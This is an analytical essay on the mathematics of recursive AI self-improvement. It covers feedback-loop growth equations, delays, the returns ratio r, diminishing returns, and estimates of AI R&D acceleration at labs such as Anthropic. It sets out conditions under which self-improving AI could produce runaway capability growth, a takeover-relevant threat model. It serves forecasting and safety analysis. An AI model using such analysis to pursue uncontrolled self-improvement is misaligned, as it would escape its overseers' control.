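A delay also limits how far extra research effort can speed up growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, follows a small gain in capability around the loop and defines a reproduction number, which is above 1 if the gain grows from cycle to cycle. More chips, money or researchers make the gain grow faster, but its growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the extra capability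 doubles every six months at best.

### The time-step trap

Computers often solve a differential equation by multiplying the current rate of change by a small time step, adding the result to the current value, and repeating. With a step of one year, this method turns dA/dt = A² into exactly the yearly loop described earlier. The simulation then reaches A = 2 at year 1 and continues, so its output does not show that the equation has an asymptote there.

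A step of a tenth of a year isn't small enough either. It gives A = 6.1 at year 1 and about 400 at year 1.4. A doesn't exceed the largest number that double-precision arithmetic can hold until year 2.2, when the program returns infinity. That date depends on the step size, not on the model.

This is a wrong derivation, because the program hasn't solved the modeller's own equation. The modeller can check for this by rerunning the simulation with smaller steps. If the level of A on a given date keeps climbing as the steps get smaller, instead of settling, the asymptote probably lies at or before that date. The modeller can also shorten the steps as A rises, so that each one adds the same percentage.

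But if the real rounds take a year each, the yearly step is the better model and the smooth equation is the approximation. Modellers should choose between them based on the loop they want to describe, not on which is easier to implement in software.

### Overlapping loops and continuous updates

AI companies don't work in rounds, because they start on the next model before finishing the last, but this overlap doesn't shorten the feedback loop. Suppose a company begins a training run every week and each run takes six months. A new model then comes out every week, and progress looks smooth. But each model is built using only what the company knew when its run began, so an improvement still takes six months to go around the loop. Overlapping runs replace the discrete steps with a delay equation, whose solution doesn't become infinite in finite time.

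Much the same is true when companies learn from each other. Burtsev shows that improvements passing between organisations can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. This strengthens the feedback, but it doesn't restore the asymptote as long as every route for an improvement takes at least some minimum time.

Continuous updating is harder to dismiss because some improvements don't need a new training run. Faster code for running a model can take effect almost at once, as can a better scaffold (the software that gives the model instructions and tools). If such a loop had no delay and could sustain a growth exponent above 1 on its own, A would reach infinity by a fixed date no matter how slow the other loops were. Li and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, since all the AI labour in their delayed model passes through the delay.

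Ord replies that the fast loops improve only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might find some gains, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off while the model inside stays the same. This seems right for scaffolds, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem still excludes infinity, because even a scaffold takes a few seconds to rewrite and test, but a minimum that short does little to rule out very rapid progress.

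Discrete steps don't prevent a blow-up by themselves either. In Li and colleagues' basic model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and each one immediately speeds up the search for the next. If every improvement adds 10%, the first takes 19 days on average with the figures above, and each later wait is about 3.6% shorter than the one before. The average waits add up to 17 months, so A is certain to reach infinity in finite time. The asymptote disappears only when Li and colleagues add a fixed delay.

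For a forecast, how long the smooth equation stays accurate matters more. As a rough guide, it fails once the doubling time falls to the length of a round. The curve dA/dt = A^1.1 from the previous section has its asymptote at year 10. With six-month rounds, the equation fails by this guide when A is about 26, before year 3. With one-month rounds, it lasts until A is about 1.6 billion, near year 9. A sceptic can therefore use the generation time to argue against the asymptote in both cases, but against the first thousandfold gain only if the rounds are long.

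### Real loops and the path they produce

The loops that could contribute to an intelligence explosion differ greatly in length. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of data, takes months, and improving a scaffold takes seconds. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, usually falls between pretraining and scaffolds. Ord expects AI to shorten many of these times substantially, but expects each to have a minimum. He suggests governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

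Once rounds reach their minimum length, the shape of growth depends on how much each round adds. A fixed amount per round gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage keeps rising with A, as in the loop that adds A², growth is still super-exponential but has no vertical asymptote. A minimum round length therefore doesn't by itself make growth exponential.

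Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible, and it leads him to describe progress in several phases. Progress begins as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then levels off as A approaches a ceiling.

As an invented example, suppose each round raises A by 20%. When humans do the research, each round takes six months, so A grows 44% a year. From month 0, AI makes each round 10% shorter than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of one month.

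| Month | Rounds completed | Length of next round | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 3.5 months | 2.5 |
| 39 | 10 | 2.1 months | 6.2 |
| 50 | 17 | 1 month | 22 |
| 60 | 27 | 1 month | 137 |
| 84 | 51 | 1 month | 10,900 |

Without the minimum, the lengths of the rounds would add up to 60 months, and A would reach infinity then. With it, A continues past month 60 on the exponential it joined in month 50, growing about ninefold a year. The two versions stay fairly close until late, but by month 59, A is about 1,020 without the minimum and 114 with it. If there is a ceiling at one million, growth has to slow down before month 109, when the exponential would pass it.

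The minimum length of a round greatly affects how fast the later exponential grows. If rounds can't take less than three months, A eventually doubles roughly every year. If they can shrink to a week, A eventually grows about 13,000-fold a year, still with no asymptote. Both figures assume that the fiftieth round yields as large a percentage gain as the first.

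## Checking whether improvements get harder to find

The fiftieth round of improvements may yield much less than the first, or require many more resources. The original argument for an intelligence explosion, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), doesn't account for either possibility. It starts with a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design an even better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in David Chalmers, *The Singularity*, 2010).

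### The premise Good left out

Each machine in a sequence can be better than the last while the total improvement stays small. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Chalmers gives this halving series as a way Good's argument could fail.

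The gains could also stay the same size while each takes more research to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a fixed stock of chips that at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. Four researchers then need 4.5 months for the next 18 papers, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, the third doubling takes just over a month, and an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total.

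Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Good's error was to assume, without saying so, that it takes less than twice as much, which is the same condition as r above 1. If extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the research needed for a doubling rises by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time. A factor of 3 corresponds to r = 0.63, a factor of 2 to r = 1, and a factor of 1.5 to r = 1.71.

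### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers states a premise, the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the formal version, if one system has 10% more of a capacity G than another, the best system it could create must also have at least 10% more G than the best the other could create. Suppose people can build a machine with 1.1 times their own G. That machine can build one with at least 1.21 times human G, and within 49 generations G has grown a hundredfold.

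The thesis rules out the halving series, but it still allows each generation to take longer than the last, because it concerns what a system can create, not how long the work takes. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10% longer than the last. The thesis can still hold exactly, yet G grows linearly and takes about a thousand years to rise a hundredfold. Chalmers covers speed with a separate premise, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. If they ran a thousand times faster, the thousand years would shrink to one. That might be fast enough for his conclusion that superintelligence would arrive soon after AI surpasses people. But a constant speed-up leaves growth linear, so it doesn't produce the accelerating growth that most models of an explosion describe.

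Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that the relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design computers. Both objections seem right. However, Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and he concedes that diminishing returns are "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle".

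### How much harder ideas have become

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research effort produces. Their best-known case is computer chips. Thorstad reports that research productivity there fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up Moore's law (the doubling of transistor counts about every two years) only by spending far more on research.

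Over the 43 years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. A loop in which each doubling also doubled the number of researchers would accelerate as long as that increase stayed below 100%. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 6.7%, and r is the ratio of the two, or roughly 5. That is far above 1, even though chips are one of the clearest examples of ideas getting harder to find. Forethought gives similar estimates, about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, and warns that they may be somewhat too high. Chips also can't form such a loop by themselves, because someone has to build the factories.

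For the US economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimate r at 0.32, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* repeats the analysis and gets 0.25. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the one before, so growth would slow down if the loop ran only through ideas. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that an economy with AI workers can also reinvest its output in more machines and more AI. In their model, growth is still hyperbolic at r = 0.32 if the elasticity of output with respect to that capital is above 0.68. A low r therefore rules out an explosion only if the feedback runs through ideas alone.

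### The opposite mistake

Sceptics often treat diminishing returns as a reason to expect no intelligence explosion. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues, correctly, that AI researchers can't escape this, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity, "compounded over many cycles of self-improvement, would become very large".

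But the workforce compounds too. If AI software followed the pattern of chips, the twenty-first doubling would take about 15 times as much research as the first, but by then there would be a million times as many AI researchers to do it. Thorstad must also assume that the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce (β > λ). In a footnote, he correctly defines diminishing research productivity as a claim about what fixed research inputs achieve, so evidence for it can't settle what happens when the inputs grow. Many arguments for an explosion, as he notes, already include diminishing productivity in their models, and those models can still produce an explosion.

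Thorstad claims only that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas puts "substantial downward pressure" on growth, and he gives other reasons for doubt, including bottlenecks and physical limits. He also argues that people who believe in an intelligence explosion have the burden of showing that rapid growth would continue. This argument still holds after the correction, since it requires only that nobody has shown r to be above 1.

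François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, draws a stronger conclusion in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. MIRI responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In a passage quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet lists bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, and concludes that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". He says their improvement tends to be "linear or sigmoidal" (a straight line or an S-shaped curve). Science is one of his examples. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he reports roughly linear progress in every field he knows, and in the AI Podcast clip *François Chollet*, he treats the growing number of papers as a sign of the resources science consumes.

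Even if Chollet is right about all of this, the conclusion depends on whether each unit of progress adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage to A, as in the sceptics' toy model discussed earlier. If it adds a fixed amount, exponentially growing effort has produced only linear gains in A, r is falling towards zero, and automating the researchers would not cause an explosion. If it adds a fixed percentage, A is growing exponentially. For example, transistor numbers doubled every two years, which is linear progress when measured in doublings. Research effort was growing rapidly, yet r was about 5. So r can be above or below 1 when scientific progress is linear, and Chollet's "cannot" depends on an unstated choice of measure.

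### Estimates of r for software

Estimating r requires data on how fast some kind of software has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI had detailed data for only one program, the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers test each proposed change, so Epoch measured effort by the number of tests. It converted each gain in the engine's rating into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

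For four other fields, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by the number of researchers publishing relevant papers. It started with a broad range of values for r and updated on a single data point per field. The median estimate of r is above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results is statistically significant. The table adds the central values that Forethought reports for these fields and its own judgements about AI software as a whole.

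| Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Range | Share of range above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | tests of changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.13 | about 13% |
| Linear programming | authors | 1.1 | extends below 1 | over half |
| Computer vision | authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | about 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.6 | extends below 1 | over half |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | authors | 3.5 | extends below 1 | over half |
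| AI software, growing hardware | judgement | none | about 1 to 4 | all |
| AI software, fixed hardware | judgement | none | about 0.5 to 2 | half to two-thirds |

The chess range is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, and the vision range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The shares assume a normal distribution for chess and a lognormal one for vision. The share for fixed hardware is half if the possible values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and two-thirds if they are spread evenly on a linear one.

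Forethought adjusts the field estimates of r upward twice to reach its range of 1 to 4. Gains from better training, better fine-tuning and faster running multiply together, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Efficiency measures also miss new capabilities, which might plausibly double r again. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5–2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments.

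Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1. Doubling the chess estimate gives 1.66, and halving the one for vision gives 0.7. Epoch and Forethought use much of the same data but summarize it differently. Epoch doesn't consider it strong evidence that software alone could produce a singularity, while Forethought thinks a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely". The estimates by Ho and Whitfill that Chan and colleagues use are also too uncertain to show which view is right.

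Even a precise estimate of r near 1 would be of little use for predicting the near future. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. A thousandfold gain then takes 14.5 months at r = 0.9 and 7.7 months at r = 1.1. The uncertainty in r matters far more than whether the central estimate is above or below 1. Within the chess range alone, the same gain takes from 7 months at r = 1.13 to 46 years at r = 0.53.

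The pace also depends on duplication, so r alone doesn't determine it. Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but this assumes no duplication (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5 and r is still 0.7, each doubling takes only 16% longer.

### Rising difficulty and a hard ceiling

Many writers confuse the claim that improvements keep getting harder to find with the claim that A has a ceiling. If λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, then r is 0.5 and A grows linearly. Progress is slow, but A eventually passes any level. A can also have a ceiling even when r is well above 1 today.

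Adding the ceiling from the logistic equation to the research equation shows what happens to r. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.6, so that r is 1.67, and multiply the rate of progress by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. Near any level A, the effective value of β is then

β + A/(K − A)

At 1% of the ceiling, this lowers r from 1.67 to 1.64, a difference far too small to show up in any of the estimates above. As A rises, r keeps falling, and growth accelerates until A passes 29% of the ceiling, when r drops below 1. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level, the acceleration lasts for just over eight doublings.

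A physical limit on intelligence is no evidence that r is below 1 now. Forethought accepts that r must fall to zero at the limit, but sees no good reason to think the limit is only slightly above the first AI systems that can automate AI research. Developers will most likely train those systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that software could become much more efficient.

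Growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to either claim. Thorstad cites a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that extrapolated hyperbolic population growth to an infinite population in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The main reason is that people had fewer children as they became richer, not that humanity ran out of food or ideas. Better technology therefore stopped producing more people. The equivalent for AI would be if companies stopped turning better software into more research.

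### A rival explanation of the same data

Everything so far assumes that the research equation is right. Philip Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes another family of models that explains the same history without assuming that ideas get harder to find. In these models, a growing research workforce spreads over a growing number of products. Suppose that 100 researchers work on 10 products, and each product improves by 2% a year. Later there are 1,800 researchers and 180 products, and each product still improves by 2% a year. Research productivity, measured across the whole economy, has fallen eighteenfold, although no product has become harder to improve.

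Bloom and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that effort had to grow even within individual product lines, such as chips. Trammell reports a reply by Aghion and colleagues that when a product becomes too hard to improve, firms may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Improving each product can then get harder even if research as a whole does not.

In nearly all of these rival models, a fixed number of researchers per product gives exponential growth. Trammell noticed that concentrating the same researchers on fewer and fewer products would then make growth faster and faster. The models therefore have the strange implication that an economy could produce infinite output in arbitrarily little time just by cutting its range of products quickly enough.

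He sees two ways to avoid dismissing the models. One is to suppose that adding researchers to a single product soon stops helping, which would limit how fast anyone can improve it. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would then lead at most to double-exponential growth in output, as robots build more robots at a steadily improving rate. If the same limit applied to AI software, a loop with fixed hardware could not sustain faster-than-exponential growth. In the research equation, λ would then fall towards zero as the workforce grows, whereas the standard version keeps λ constant.

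The other possibility is that the economy has always been extremely inefficient, and that AI researchers could produce hyperbolic growth just by coordinating better on fewer products. They wouldn't have to be more numerous or more intelligent than earlier human researchers. Trammell finds this much less plausible. His best guess is that research productivity has slowed mostly because ideas have become harder to find, but he gives the rival models some weight because many growth theorists accept them. A modeller who uses the standard equation is therefore making a contestable assumption, and should state it.

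### Ideas that AI can't yet reach

The research equation also treats all research labour as interchangeable. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. Their ideas are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent can reach only a share h, the low ones. If x is human effort and y is agent effort, each scaled by how quickly it finds apples, then

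share of apples left = h e^(−x−y) + (1 − h) e^(−x)

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples, and one unit of human effort has left 37% of all the apples unpicked. Unlimited agent effort would reduce this to 15%, because the agent can pick only the apples within its reach. People would have needed another 0.92 units of effort to get there by themselves, so the agent can't contribute more than the equivalent of 0.92 units of human effort, however long it runs. Doubling the agent's effort therefore doesn't double the research it contributes.

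Cunningham and Shetty cite some evidence that agents behaved this way in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time by roughly 11%, but Karpathy didn't consider them groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, contributors reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, an optimiser invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two patches from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty give only a loose estimate of what agents could add to a well-studied problem in March 2026, equating it to about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

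Agents can still improve themselves in this model. Each generation picks every apple within its reach, which makes the next generation taller. Whether this continues depends on how many apples are just above the agent's current reach. Suppose one generation gains 5 centimetres. If the apples in those 5 centimetres make the next generation 6 centimetres taller, the steps keep growing. If they add only 4 centimetres, then 3.2, and so on, the agent stops growing 25 centimetres above its starting height, even if the tree has plenty of fruit higher up. It can grow further only if people pick some of the higher apples or find another way to make it taller.

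Cunningham and Shetty state the condition for self-sustaining progress as f × β > 1, where f is the density of apples at the agent's height and β is the height gained per apple (not the idea-difficulty parameter). The derivation has a small error when people have already picked some of the apples above the agent. If they have picked half of them, each step up yields half as many new apples, so f has to be twice as high to sustain progress. The formula is correct if people have picked nothing, or once agents reach higher than people can. Cunningham and Shetty present the model as a proof of concept and don't use it to predict whether progress will sustain itself.

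The estimates of r are based on the work of human researchers, who can reach all the apples in the model, so an r of 1.4 in past data doesn't guarantee that agents with a shorter reach could sustain the feedback loop. This problem disappears if AI can do every research task as well as people, which the research equation with L = C × A assumes.

### Which conclusions change

These corrections undermine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. An explosion from better software alone requires r to stay above 1 for as long as the explosion lasts, and he gave no reason to expect that. The sceptics also need more than strong evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. To rule out a software explosion, they need to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, and for chips the increase was about 14%. With hardware fixed, current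 estimates for AI software leave both outcomes open, so anyone who is confident either way needs an argument that doesn't rely on them.

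## Checking that the feedback loops are drawn and added correctly

The returns ratio r describes a single loop, in which more efficient software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, who then improve the software. Better AI can also speed up research by making each AI researcher more capable, or by earning money for more chips. A model that omits one of these loops underestimates the feedback, and can show progress fading when it would actually accelerate. Counting a loop twice can cause the opposite error.

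### Drawing the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw each of their models as a graph, in which arrows show what affects what. The procedure works for any model:

1. List every quantity that affects progress, including those the model holds fixed.
2. Separate stocks, which build up over time, from flows, which are amounts per month. Software efficiency, A, is a stock, and the monthly improvement in it, dA/dt, is a flow.
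3. Draw an arrow from each quantity to everything it affects directly, and label the arrow with the elasticity, holding all other inputs fixed.
4. Trace every route from A to dA/dt, and multiply the elasticities along it.
5. Add up the results for all the routes.

The elasticities along a route multiply because each arrow acts on the result of the one before. If 1% more efficiency makes AI researchers 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability yields 0.4% more improvement a month, the route has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding the strengths of all routes gives the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. In the research equation with AI labour, this total is the growth exponent p, so progress accelerates if p is above 1.

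Stocks and flows are easy to confuse in a diagram. If a company doubles its research staff overnight, it may improve its software twice as fast from then on, but the software is no more efficient the next morning. An arrow straight from staff to software efficiency would wrongly imply an immediate jump.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, and its modeller draws three loops:

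- Past improvements affect the search for new ones directly, with an elasticity of 0.4.
- More efficient software runs proportionally more AI researchers (1), and 1% more of them yield 0.3% more improvement. The loop's strength is 0.3.
- More efficient software makes each AI researcher more capable, with the strength of 0.2 calculated above.

In one example, a model's feedback loops add up to 0.9, so progress should fade. A colleague objects that more efficient software also makes AI labour cheaper, and she adds a loop of 0.3 for this, which brings the total to 1.2. But on a fixed stock of chips, halving the cost of each AI researcher is the same as running twice as many of them, which the original total already included. Her derivation is wrong because it counts one loop twice.

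The modeller did leave out a feedback loop, though. AI researchers test their ideas by training small models, and more efficient training lets them run more of these experiments on the same chips. If 1% more experiments yield 0.2% more improvement, the correct total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. By leaving out this loop, the modeller implicitly assumed that the number of experiments never changes.

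The table gives the time A takes to rise a thousandfold if it starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Loops counted | Total | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| The original three, with AI labour counted twice | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| All four, each counted once | 1.1 | 5.0 |

The colleague was right that progress would accelerate, but only because one mistake made up for the other.

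Double counting is harder to spot when the numbers come from data. Suppose the company estimates the direct effect of past improvements from its own records of a period when better software already let it run more AI researchers. The estimate includes the loop through AI labour, so adding that loop separately counts it twice.

### Loops that pass through another stock

Adding up the routes works only if A is the only stock in the loops. Chips are a stock too, and a company whose AI earns money can buy more of them. Suppose the elasticities are as follows.

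| 1% more of | Software improvement rises by | Chip purchases rise by |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Chips | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Neither software nor chips would sustain an acceleration alone. The loop from software to chips and back has a strength of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and adding this to the strengths of the other loops gives 0.9. But this sum leaves out the money that the extra chips earn, which buys more chips.

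Suppose software efficiency is 1% higher and the stock of chips 0.54% higher. Software improvement then rises by 1.07% and chip purchases by 0.58%. Each flow rises by about 1.07 times as much as its stock, so both growth rates increase. This factor of 1.07 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table. Davidson and colleagues proved that growth accelerates when this eigenvalue is above 1, however many stocks there are. With two stocks whose feedbacks on themselves are each below 1, growth accelerates if the product of the cross-links (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1) is larger than the product of the shortfalls from 1 (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

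Burtsev's result about companies that learn from each other comes from the same mathematics. If two companies each have a loop strength of 0.8 and each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

### The graphs of Cunningham and colleagues

In the baseline graph, software efficiency and training compute together determine AI capability, C. Human researchers, existing efficiency and AI capability then determine how fast efficiency improves. With people and computing power fixed, acceleration sustains itself if

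(elasticity of dA/dt to A) + (elasticity of dA/dt to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The product is the core feedback loop, from efficiency to capability and back to efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues then add data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers to the graph. These inputs create no new loops as long as they come from outside the model, so the condition stays the same. A shortage of any of them could still weaken the core loop as A rises, which the next check covers.

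Another graph splits the software into two parts, and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose each part uses half the computing power, and AI makes the part it can improve a hundred times as efficient. Total use falls only to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because the loop can be above 1 for a while and then weaken.

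They also consider a separate loop in which AI makes itself cheaper to run, but they think it is currently weak. In the contest to train a GPT-2-level model quickly, the gains from spending more on AI agents levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors could still achieve a 1% speed-up for about $2,500.

The largest graph adds money. More capable AI raises output, which pays for chips and data. Output can mean the whole economy's output or one company's revenue, and the strength of the loop may depend on which is used. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by Potlogea and Ho (2025), contrasts economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP in ten years, with people who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. If Acemoglu is right, the economy-wide loop is very weak, but an AI company's own revenue could still pay for many more chips.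 Potlogea and Ho's model of automation and investment, GATE, produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only on the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and multiply three quantities:

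- *The return to research, about 1.* This is the returns ratio r. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year.
- *The gain in capability from efficiency, about 6.5.* Tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.
- *The gain in research effort from capability.* There is almost no direct evidence for this, so they solve for the value that would bring the product to 1.

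That value is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They conclude that each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025. At that time, the evidence for any speed-up was inconclusive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

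The comparison contains a small error because it mixes two scales. The threshold of 0.15 is logarithmic and corresponds to a gain of about 17% per point, while the 9% estimate is an ordinary percentage. On the logarithmic scale the estimate is 0.087, which gives the core loop a strength of 0.56, so the correction slightly widens the gap between the estimate and the threshold. For the loop's strength to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

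The return to research matters much more. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency across the whole development process rises tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return is 2.1 instead of 1, and the core loop has a strength of 1.18. But if the true productivity gain is twofold instead of fourfold, the strength falls to 0.59. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on poorly known numbers. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

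### Signs that the loop is strengthening

The 9% is also an average over all 16 points, but the condition depends on the latest gains. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

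Other evidence also points to larger gains from AI. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. That is an increase of 54% in the first year and a forecast increase of 25% in the second. The loop strengthens only if each added point of capability raises productivity by a larger percentage than the last, so these answers don't show that it will strengthen.

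A check by METR (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce. If coding was half the job and the extra code is as good as the old, each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done (8^0.5). Over 16 ECI points, that is a compound gain of 6.7% per point.

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards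 Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

A doubled pace of progress doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1. If outside inputs such as chips and staff grow steadily, a loop of strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the growth they cause by 1/(1 − s), so a loop of strength 0.5 doubles it. Burtsev likewise concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A doubling does show that the feedback matters, and a small further rise in s would then have a large effect. At 0.8, growth would be five times as fast as without the loop.

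### A network of research sectors

Davidson and colleagues model the whole economy as a network in which research in one sector raises productivity in others. In the technological loop, better chips and software provide more AI labour for further research on chips and software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for investment in more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. This happens when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put it in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

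Applying the condition requires only labour's share of income, the rate of diminishing returns in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is just 13%. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. At 8% automation, long-run growth has already doubled.

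A much simpler calculation than theirs comes close to the 13%. Let AI do a share f of the tasks in every sector, and let AI labour grow at a rate x while human labour stays constant. Research effort then grows at fx. Take r as 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the economy as a whole, as in the previous section, and 1 for software. AI labour grows because chips and software improve and because the economy buys more chips as output grows at a rate g:

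x = g + (5 + 1)fx

Output grows because of better technology in general, more capital (with a 40% share of income) and more AI doing the work that earns labour its 60%:

g = 0.32fx + 0.4g + 0.6fx

Both equations allow steady growth only if f is 0.133. With more automation than that, growth accelerates.

The 13% figure is based on the assumption that slow progress on the remaining human tasks never holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

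### Why the two papers reach different answers

The simulation that gave a singularity within six years assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere. The table uses the same simple calculation to compare this with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. It gives the strength of each loop that feeds back into the growth of AI labour, first with their present-day figure for software and then with software research fully automated.

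| Loop | Software research at its present-day estimate | Full automation of software research |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research, 5% automated | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output and investment, 5% automated | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.89 | 1.33 |

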